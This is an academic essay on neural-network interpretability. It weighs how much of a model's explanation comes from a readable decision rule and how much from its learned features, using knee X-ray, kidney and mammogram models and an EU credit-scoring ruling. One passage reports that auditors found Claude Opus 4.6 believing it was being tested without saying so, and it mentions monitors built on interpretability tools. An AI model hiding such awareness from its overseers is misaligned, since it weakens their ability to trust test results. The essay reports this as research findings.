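The regress ends at the network's first layer, because the meaning of its inputs is already fixed. Suppose a unit there subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour on the right. It gives zero wherever the image is evenly bright and a positive number wherever the image gets brighter towards the right. Anyone can see from the two weights, −1 and +1, that this holds for all possible images, without checking a sample. In principle, a person could work upwards from such units, one layer at a time, until they reached "bone spurs". But that person would have interpreted the backbone, as the argument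 predicts, and very few later units are as simple.

It may be possible to stop well before interpreting the whole backbone. If the labels "windows", "wheels" and "car" were all wrong, it would be a strange coincidence for the weights to place windows above wheels. The arrangement therefore supports the three labels together, much as Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws supports a psychological test even if no single law is certain. But "shiny rectangles" above "dark discs" would give the same weights, and a detector of those might also respond to a pram.

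Labels in the middle of a network can also turn out to be wrong after years of use. *Zoom In* made another unit of InceptionV1 famous because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts into one unit. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that reading of his own earlier evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the unit responds to a pointed, V-like shape that cats and cars share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Anyone who had used "cats and cars" to explain a later feature would have had to rewrite the explanation, even though none of the weights had changed.

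A label can also be wrong for a subtler reason. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. That description may be accurate, but an account of a later feature depends on the neuron's effects.

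Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, raises the possibility that the middle of a deep network contains nothing meaningful to find. In a linear regression, nearly every variable corresponds to some aspect of what is being modelled. In a deep network, the inputs and outputs do, but Duede argues that the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that the units in between do as well. Physicists have modelled the flow of liquids with imaginary particles on a grid, although the grid lines correspond to nothing in the liquid. If a backbone is like that, engineers could follow its calculation perfectly without finding any part that represents, for example, a wheel.

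The neuron studies of 2026 count against this as a general claim, at least for language models. But they mostly show that people can describe when a neuron is active and what effect it then has. Duede's standard is higher because it requires the neuron to correspond to some part of the world.

### Meaning from outside the network

So far the argument's critics have said that knowing the computation isn't necessary. Some philosophers think it isn't sufficient either. According to externalism, what a word, picture or internal state is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. A photograph shows Anna and not her identical twin because Anna was standing in front of the camera, and no examination of the print would reveal this.

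Cappelen and Dever apply this view to neural networks. In their main example, a bank turns down a woman called Lucie for a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections and all their weights. She can't learn from any of this why 550 measures creditworthiness rather than something else. With different training data, the same program might have assessed people's political affiliation instead. On their account, the output is a credit score because of external facts, such as how people trained the network.

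For a cleaner example, suppose engineers have worked out the knee model's whole backbone and found that A rises with bright, pointed projections at the edge of a bone. At this hospital, the projections are bone spurs. Now imagine another country where a harmless mineral deposit looks exactly the same on film, and where radiologists graded the deposits and trained a network that ended up with identical weights. A is a score for spurs in the first network and for deposits in the second. The engineers couldn't discover this by studying the backbones, because the only difference is in what the projections in the patients' knees are.

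Interpreting the backbone would therefore not be enough to settle a feature's meaning. We would also need to know how knees produce films, which depends on anatomy and the physics of X-rays.

Externalism is less help to someone who hoped to avoid interpreting the backbone altogether. It can explain why a high bone spur score on a film without spurs is a mistake, because radiologists' grades of spurs shaped the score and spurs are therefore what it is supposed to track. But it gives no estimate of how often such mistakes happen. If the score responds to the portable mark on some patients' films, an externalist can still maintain that it *means* "bone spurs" and is wrong about those patients, but then the doctor's explanation to them would be wrong too. To explain the decision, the doctor has to know what moved the score, and a training history that makes the score about spurs doesn't guarantee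 that spurs moved it.

Cappelen and Dever also suggest that studying a network's internal computation may be irrelevant to explaining its decisions. They point out that people have always explained their actions without knowing anything about how their brains work. But people also give sincere explanations that are false, and a listener who suspects this can ask questions and draw on a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained backbone. They also admit that Lucie can't yet use their theory to find out why the network rated her as high risk.

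### How much of a network people can interpret now

If verifying features did require interpreting the backbone, the difficulty of interpreting it would matter a great deal. At the end of 2026, the evidence on how hard this is remains mixed.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult to reach. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

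These decisions are weaker evidence than they might seem, because a team can drop a goal when other work becomes more pressing. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to whether full interpretation is possible. For example, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have misbehaved in ways that need urgent investigation.

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activations without explaining the mechanism that produces them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was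 being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed such findings with other methods.

If this works, people can learn what an internal state represents without knowing how the network arrived at it, which is further evidence against the third premise. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could come to use a phrase in a way no reader would guess and still rebuild just as well, so the descriptions need checking too. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already bases monitors on tools of this kind but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

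The most optimistic evidence comes from Cammarata, who counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that with current tools, he finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The model hasn't changed, so the improvement comes from better tools, and perhaps from a looser standard.

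Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay interesting but thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since it might play quite a different role in combination with others. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

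Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% needn't contradict each other, because someone can know what most individual neurons represent without knowing how they work together. Shone and Dunlap provide some independent support for the claim about individual neurons. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But the meaning of a late feature depends on how the neurons work together, which is a separate matter.

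Cammarata himself warns against relying on the percentages, because they depend on how much weight weak activations are given. A neuron that is highly active for the *Titanic* is also slightly active for other voyages and for steam engines. Weak activations like these may not matter to someone who wants to know what a neuron mainly responds to, but they affect the result of the knee formula, which multiplies a joint narrowing score of 0.4 by 1.5 whether the score comes from slight narrowing or from something loosely related to it.

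His results on image networks bear most directly on the bird model. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were legible too. Inception-v3 is only about three times as large as InceptionV1, so people might be able to interpret a backbone for birds or knees if engineers trained it with legibility in mind. The readable head would still have saved little of that work, but it would be reasonable to ask a hospital's supplier to do it.

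## How the burden divides between rule and features

Even if people could read the whole backbone, it would be useful to know how much of the explanation comes from the knee formula and how much from the features. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a way to judge this kind of division half a century ago, in a paper that used hearts and assembly lines as examples.

### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

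Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that when biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood, they explain what a larger system can do, not why animals have hearts, as most philosophers had assumed. Biologists divide a capacity of the whole, such as transporting oxygen, into simpler capacities of its parts and show how these combine. An assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker can do one task and the tasks follow in the right order. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake from a recipe because no single instruction takes special skill. Cummins calls the organisation of the parts the program.

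Such an analysis can be true and still explain very little. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of the whole system. Cummins proposes that an analysis is more interesting to the extent that:

1. the parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain,
2. they are different in kind from it, and
3. the program that organises them is complex.

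A wider gap between the parts and the whole tends to take a more sophisticated program to close. Cummins describes the program as absorbing more or less of the "explanatory burden", and admits there is no sharp line between good and trivial cases.

He wasn't writing about classifiers, but his tests apply to them if we treat the head as the program and the scoring of each feature as the capacity of a part. The better the head does on these tests, the more of the explanation comes from the head rather than the features.

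### Three medical models

The knee model can recognise severe arthritis on an X-ray, and its parts can score bone spurs and joint narrowing. Scoring spurs is somewhat easier than judging severity, but both tasks involve finding a pattern in pixels, and scoring spurs still takes a deep network. The formula explains little, because it consists of two multiplications, a sum and a threshold, but it replaces one judgement about severity with two about things a radiologist can point to.

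An invented scorecard for kidney failure gives a patient one point each for high creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood), high potassium and high urea. Two or more points mean a high risk of kidney failure within two days. The scorecard is as simple as the knee formula, but a laboratory can measure creatinine by adding a chemical and recording a change of colour, which is a much simpler and quite different kind of task from forecasting an illness.

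This is odd on Cummins's account, because a wide gap should need a complex program. The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because doctors diagnose kidney failure partly from creatinine itself, and physiologists had to discover that it was worth measuring. Simple rules often match deep networks on structured data, as Rudin argues, perhaps also because the people who chose and prepared the features had already solved much of the problem.

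A dense network can use equally familiar measurements. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, discusses one by Tomašev and colleagues that uses health records to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. A blood test is very different from this forecast, and the program that gets from one to the other is extremely complex. By Cummins's tests, this program should account for more of the explanation than the head does in either other model, but nobody can state the program. Tomašev and colleagues set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed. They also tested how well the network predicted related quantities, such as known markers of kidney injury. Grote considers these checks useful, but thinks that with so many variables they can't guarantee stable performance.

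Cummins's tests therefore show whether the explanation has to come from a model's rule or its features, but not whether anyone has provided it. For the kidney network, it has to come from the rule, and nobody has managed to explain the network that way. For the scorecard and the knee model, most of it has to come from the features. A doctor can look up creatinine, which the scorecard uses, in a textbook, but the knee model's spur score comes from one particular network.

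### A head with one feature

A mammogram model might have a head that takes a single feature, labelled "malignant", and reports cancer when its value is above 0.5. This rule is easy to apply and describes exactly what the head computes. But if a patient asks why the model reported cancer, the only answer from the rule is that her "malignant" score was 0.93, which doesn't explain what in her mammogram produced that score.

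This head fails all of Cummins's tests because its only part has the same capacity as the whole. Anyone could turn any black box into such a model by calling its output a feature and adding a threshold, so if a readable rule were enough to make a model interpretable, every classifier would be interpretable.

A readable rule over accurately named features can still fail to explain a decision, and checking what a feature means doesn't help much. Suppose biopsies agree with the score for 10,000 patients in a row. The label is then well supported and the rule is still clear, but the patient still doesn't know what on her mammogram led to the result.

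The one-feature model easily satisfies the definition by Barbiero and colleagues, which compares translating before and after reasoning, and this is a weakness of the definition. With a single yes-or-no concept, the complete check has only two rows, so the easiest model to verify is also the least informative. The definition covers whether a user can predict the output from the features, but a good explanation also needs features that are simpler than the output.

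The threshold carries a little information, but about the hospital's policy rather than the patient's breast. If the hospital reported cancer at scores of 0.2 or higher, a patient with a score of 0.3 would learn that the hospital prefers false alarms to missed cancers, and that another hospital might have cleared her.

Grote describes a real mammogram model, by Barnett and colleagues, that does better. It compares the edge of a lesion with examples that radiologists have marked and then estimates the probability of cancer. The edge is a more specific feature than malignancy, and a doctor can look at it. The model's AUC was about 0.07 lower than the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so we don't know whether the design reduced accuracy.

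### Moving the boundary

Designers decide where the backbone stops and the head begins, and Grote asks what the boundaries of a model are in the first place. Suppose the knee model uses Inception-v3, the backbone of the bird model. Its predictions would be the same with the boundary in any of these places:

| Boundary | Features | What it takes to understand the features | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
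| After the final score | One, "severe arthritis" | Comparing it with diagnoses | A threshold |
| After the concept scores | Two, "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing" | Radiologists' grades and edited films | One line |
| Just before the concept scores | 2,048 unnamed numbers | Studying each one, perhaps without finding a name | Two long weighted sums, then one line |
| After the first layer | Simple contrasts between neighbouring pixels | Reading a few dozen weights for each type of unit | Nearly the whole network |
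| At the pixels | 268,203 brightness values | Almost nothing | The whole network, with about 22 million parameters |

The rule gets harder to read at every step down the table, but the features are hardest to understand in the middle. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) warns that even when someone knows which features a model tracks and what each unit contributes, the features may still look inscrutable or gerrymandered, with boundaries that make no apparent sense.

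A decision can be hard to understand even when the rule and the features are each clear. *Interpretability in ML* describes a linear classifier for handwritten digits with a weight for each pixel. The rule is a weighted sum, like the knee formula, and each feature has a definite meaning, such as the brightness of the fifth pixel in the tenth row. But the weights by themselves are hard to interpret, because people don't think about digits one pixel at a time.

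Moving the boundary between a model's backbone and its head doesn't change the steps from pixels to prediction, since every step that leaves the head joins the backbone. But it may change how much of a problem the opaque steps are, because that doesn't depend only on how many there are.

A hypothetical network takes a photograph of a handwritten sum, such as 3 + 4, and outputs 7. If the boundary between features and rule is drawn at the pixels, the rule is the whole network, and if it is drawn at the output, the rule is as empty as the one for "malignant". But if a layer in between holds just two features, the first digit and the second, and the boundary is drawn there, the rule is addition. The opaque part is then how the network recognises each digit, which does little harm because anyone can check the digits against the photograph.

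*Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how it does so, because the task is well known. On Sullivan's view, the limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of insight into how a model relates to the thing it models. Recognising digits is close to a known task. Scoring bone spurs is less so, because fewer people can check the result and the film may be ambiguous. Interpreting an unnamed number from the middle of a network isn't a known task.

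A boundary between the features and the rule can make both sides manageable if the problem has intermediate quantities that people can check for themselves, and if the network really passes its information through them. A concept bottleneck is meant to force the network to do this, and leakage is one way the bottleneck can fail.

The best division may not follow the layers, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats how to divide a network as an open problem, because neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) often don't match meaningful roles. The neuron studies of 2026 give some reason for more optimism, at least about individual neurons.

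### Four reasons to ask why

Grote holds that opacity is a problem only when it interferes with some purpose. Few doctors can explain how an ultrasound machine works, and this causes little trouble in medicine. For medical models, he names two purposes that opacity can threaten: ensuring that a model works beyond its training conditions, and helping doctors and models make good decisions together. How much of the explanation must come from the decision rule and how much from the meanings of the features depends on what people want to know.

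Predicting how the knee model will behave at a new hospital depends almost entirely on the features. The formula will be the same there, but the spur score may respond to different things. A readable head would not have prevented similar problems with two other kinds of medical model. Grote cites networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of patients' shoulders. In the other case, poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that a model for diabetic eye disease couldn't grade.

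The knee formula does at least show how large the feature errors must be to change a decision. The example patient's score is 0.4 above the threshold, so if both features are too high by the same amount, correcting them would change the prediction only if that amount is at least 0.4/3.5, or about 0.11. An engineer can compare this limit with the errors that radiologists find in a sample of films.

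An engineer looking for a fault needs both the rule and the features. Suppose the patient turns out to have a healthy knee. The spur score contributed most to the total, so it makes sense to examine it first. But to recognise 0.8 as a mistake, the engineer has to know what the score is supposed to measure and then look at the film. The kidney network is easier to debug in one respect, because anyone who knows the normal range for creatinine can spot a value entered in the wrong units without understanding the rule.

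Understanding the disease takes more than knowing the model's rule and what its features mean. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world. Someone could know what the spur score tracks and how the formula uses it without knowing what wears out a knee. Grote adds that many diseases have no known reliable marker, so it can be hard to tell whether a variable in a model causes the illness or is only correlated with it.

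If every purpose needs something different, perhaps nobody needs interpretability as such. Beisbart and Räz discuss a 2020 argument for this view by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She holds that people can state the goals of interpretability, such as justifying a model or addressing discrimination, without mentioning interpretability, and should pursue them directly. On this view, a hospital worried about portable X-ray machines should test the model on films from those machines rather than ask whether the formula is "interpretable".

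Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that, like money, it may be useful for many purposes at once. The comparison with money suits the knee formula quite well, since anyone who understands the formula can use it to trace faults, set error limits, and probably answer questions that nobody has asked yet. It suits the feature names less well. "Bone spurs" may be a good enough name for sorting patients at one hospital but misleading at the next, so each use needs its own check. Krishnan's advice therefore seems better for features than for rules.

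Grote still prefers models that are interpretable by design. He distinguishes a strong version of this approach, which uses only simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which combines a deep network with more readable parts. He favours the moderate version because he doubts that simple models can replace the best networks on tasks such as diagnosis from images. He would also choose a reasonably well understood model that works stably in different settings over one that performs superbly in some conditions and fails badly in others. But the knee model shows that a readable head on a deep backbone doesn't guarantee that stability.

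### A refused phone contract

People also ask for an explanation so that they can challenge a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting.

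This information covers the decision logic but almost nothing about the features, and an Austrian court found that it wasn't enough. The Vienna court that later had to enforce this finding also saw clear signs that the information was false. It showed that CK had very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the regulation requires. The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.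 The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Suppose a lender uses the knee formula with new labels:

score = 2.0 × "financial stability" + 1.5 × "payment discipline" − 1.8

A deep network computes both features from the customer's bank records, and nobody has checked what the features measure. The judgment doesn't discuss learned scores, so it is uncertain whether disclosing this formula would satisfy it. The formula is short, so the Court's objection to complex formulas doesn't apply. The lender could also argue that the two scores are personal data, since the Court applies the regulation to data that a company generates about someone. If so, telling a customer that a higher "payment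 discipline" score would have led to a loan would describe a change in her data.

But the formula alone probably isn't enough. It doesn't show which of the customer's bank records lowered her score, so she wouldn't know what to dispute. And if "payment discipline" mainly tracks her postcode, the lender has described a principle it didn't apply. The lender can't rule this out without checking what the feature measures.

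The lender could give a better explanation without checking either name. It could change the customer's records, run the whole model again, and report, for instance, that with two fewer late payments she would have got the loan. The Court suggests this sort of information, and the lender could provide it just as well for a dense network with no readable head. It would give her something to check and dispute, though not a complete account of the lender's principles.

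The method works because customers recognise the items in their bank records. A patient can't use the fact that a darker pixel would have changed the diagnosis, so a useful explanation of the knee model has to be about spurs or something else a person can see. Grote doubts that patients should have to interpret explanations of a model's output at all. He would have doctors or consent forms give them more general information about how the model works.

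### Three ways to assign the burden

One argument for placing the burden mainly in the rule is that if a radiologist replaced the backbone and typed in both scores by hand, the formula would explain the decisions exactly as before. Cummins observes that the physical details of the parts matter less as the program provides more of the explanation, so a person and a machine that solve the same problem may have largely the same explanation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly accepts "mechanism sketches" of neural networks, which deliberately leave out structural details.

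This works well for the handwritten sum, where people can easily check that the network identifies the same digits they do. For the knee, it requires assuming that the network's findings match what the radiologist would have found. The knee program also contributes so little to the result that Cummins's observation hardly applies to it.

Experiments, as well as the "malignant" example, support the view that the features carry the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' study of ProtoTree, for instance, most people could follow a decision tree but couldn't tell whether its conditions held. Image models in general probably have this problem, because the backbone does nearly all the processing that turns pixels into features worth reasoning about. Not every model has it, though. The kidney network's inputs are familiar, but nobody can read its rule.

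A third position is that the burden can't be divided. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) adopts a definition of an explanation as the result of interpreting evidence, such as a model's weight. Under this definition, the evidence means nothing until someone interprets it, and neither the evidence nor the interpretation is a partial explanation on its own. According to the paper, even a sound explanation may be too complex for its audience.

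The knee formula also suggests that the division is not fixed. We can define a single feature, "joint damage", as 2.0 × "bone spurs" + 1.5 × "joint narrowing". The rule is then to predict severe arthritis when joint damage is above 1.8. The predictions are the same, but the weights have moved from the rule into the meaning of a feature. How much the rule explains therefore depends partly on how we write the model.

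Once the boundary is fixed, though, an experiment could measure how much the rule and the features each contribute. Suppose people have to predict the knee model's answers on new films. In this invented example, they get 50% right by guessing and still 50% with the formula alone, because they can't read A and B off a film. They get 80% right with the feature meanings alone and 95% with both. The formula adds nothing if people receive it first and 15 points if they receive it second. The meanings add 30 points if they come first and 45 if they come second. Averaging over the two orders gives 7.5 points to the rule and 37.5 to the features. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide joint earnings.

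Suppose the question is whether a prediction would have changed if the knee had no spurs. People need the weights to know how far the spur score would have to fall, and the feature meanings to know whether removing the spurs would lower it. If they get 50% right with either one and 90% with both, the average credits each side with 20 points, even though neither produces that gain alone. It therefore makes little sense to ask which side explains more for this question.

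Wong and colleagues' experiment on short and long rules can't separate the rule's contribution from that of the features, because every worker also saw pictures of the features. To separate them, researchers would have to withhold the rule from some people and the pictures from others.

Even when a question depends equally on the rule and the features, one can leave much more work to do than the other. Anyone can learn the knee formula in a minute, but checking the spur score for a single hospital could take thousands of graded films.
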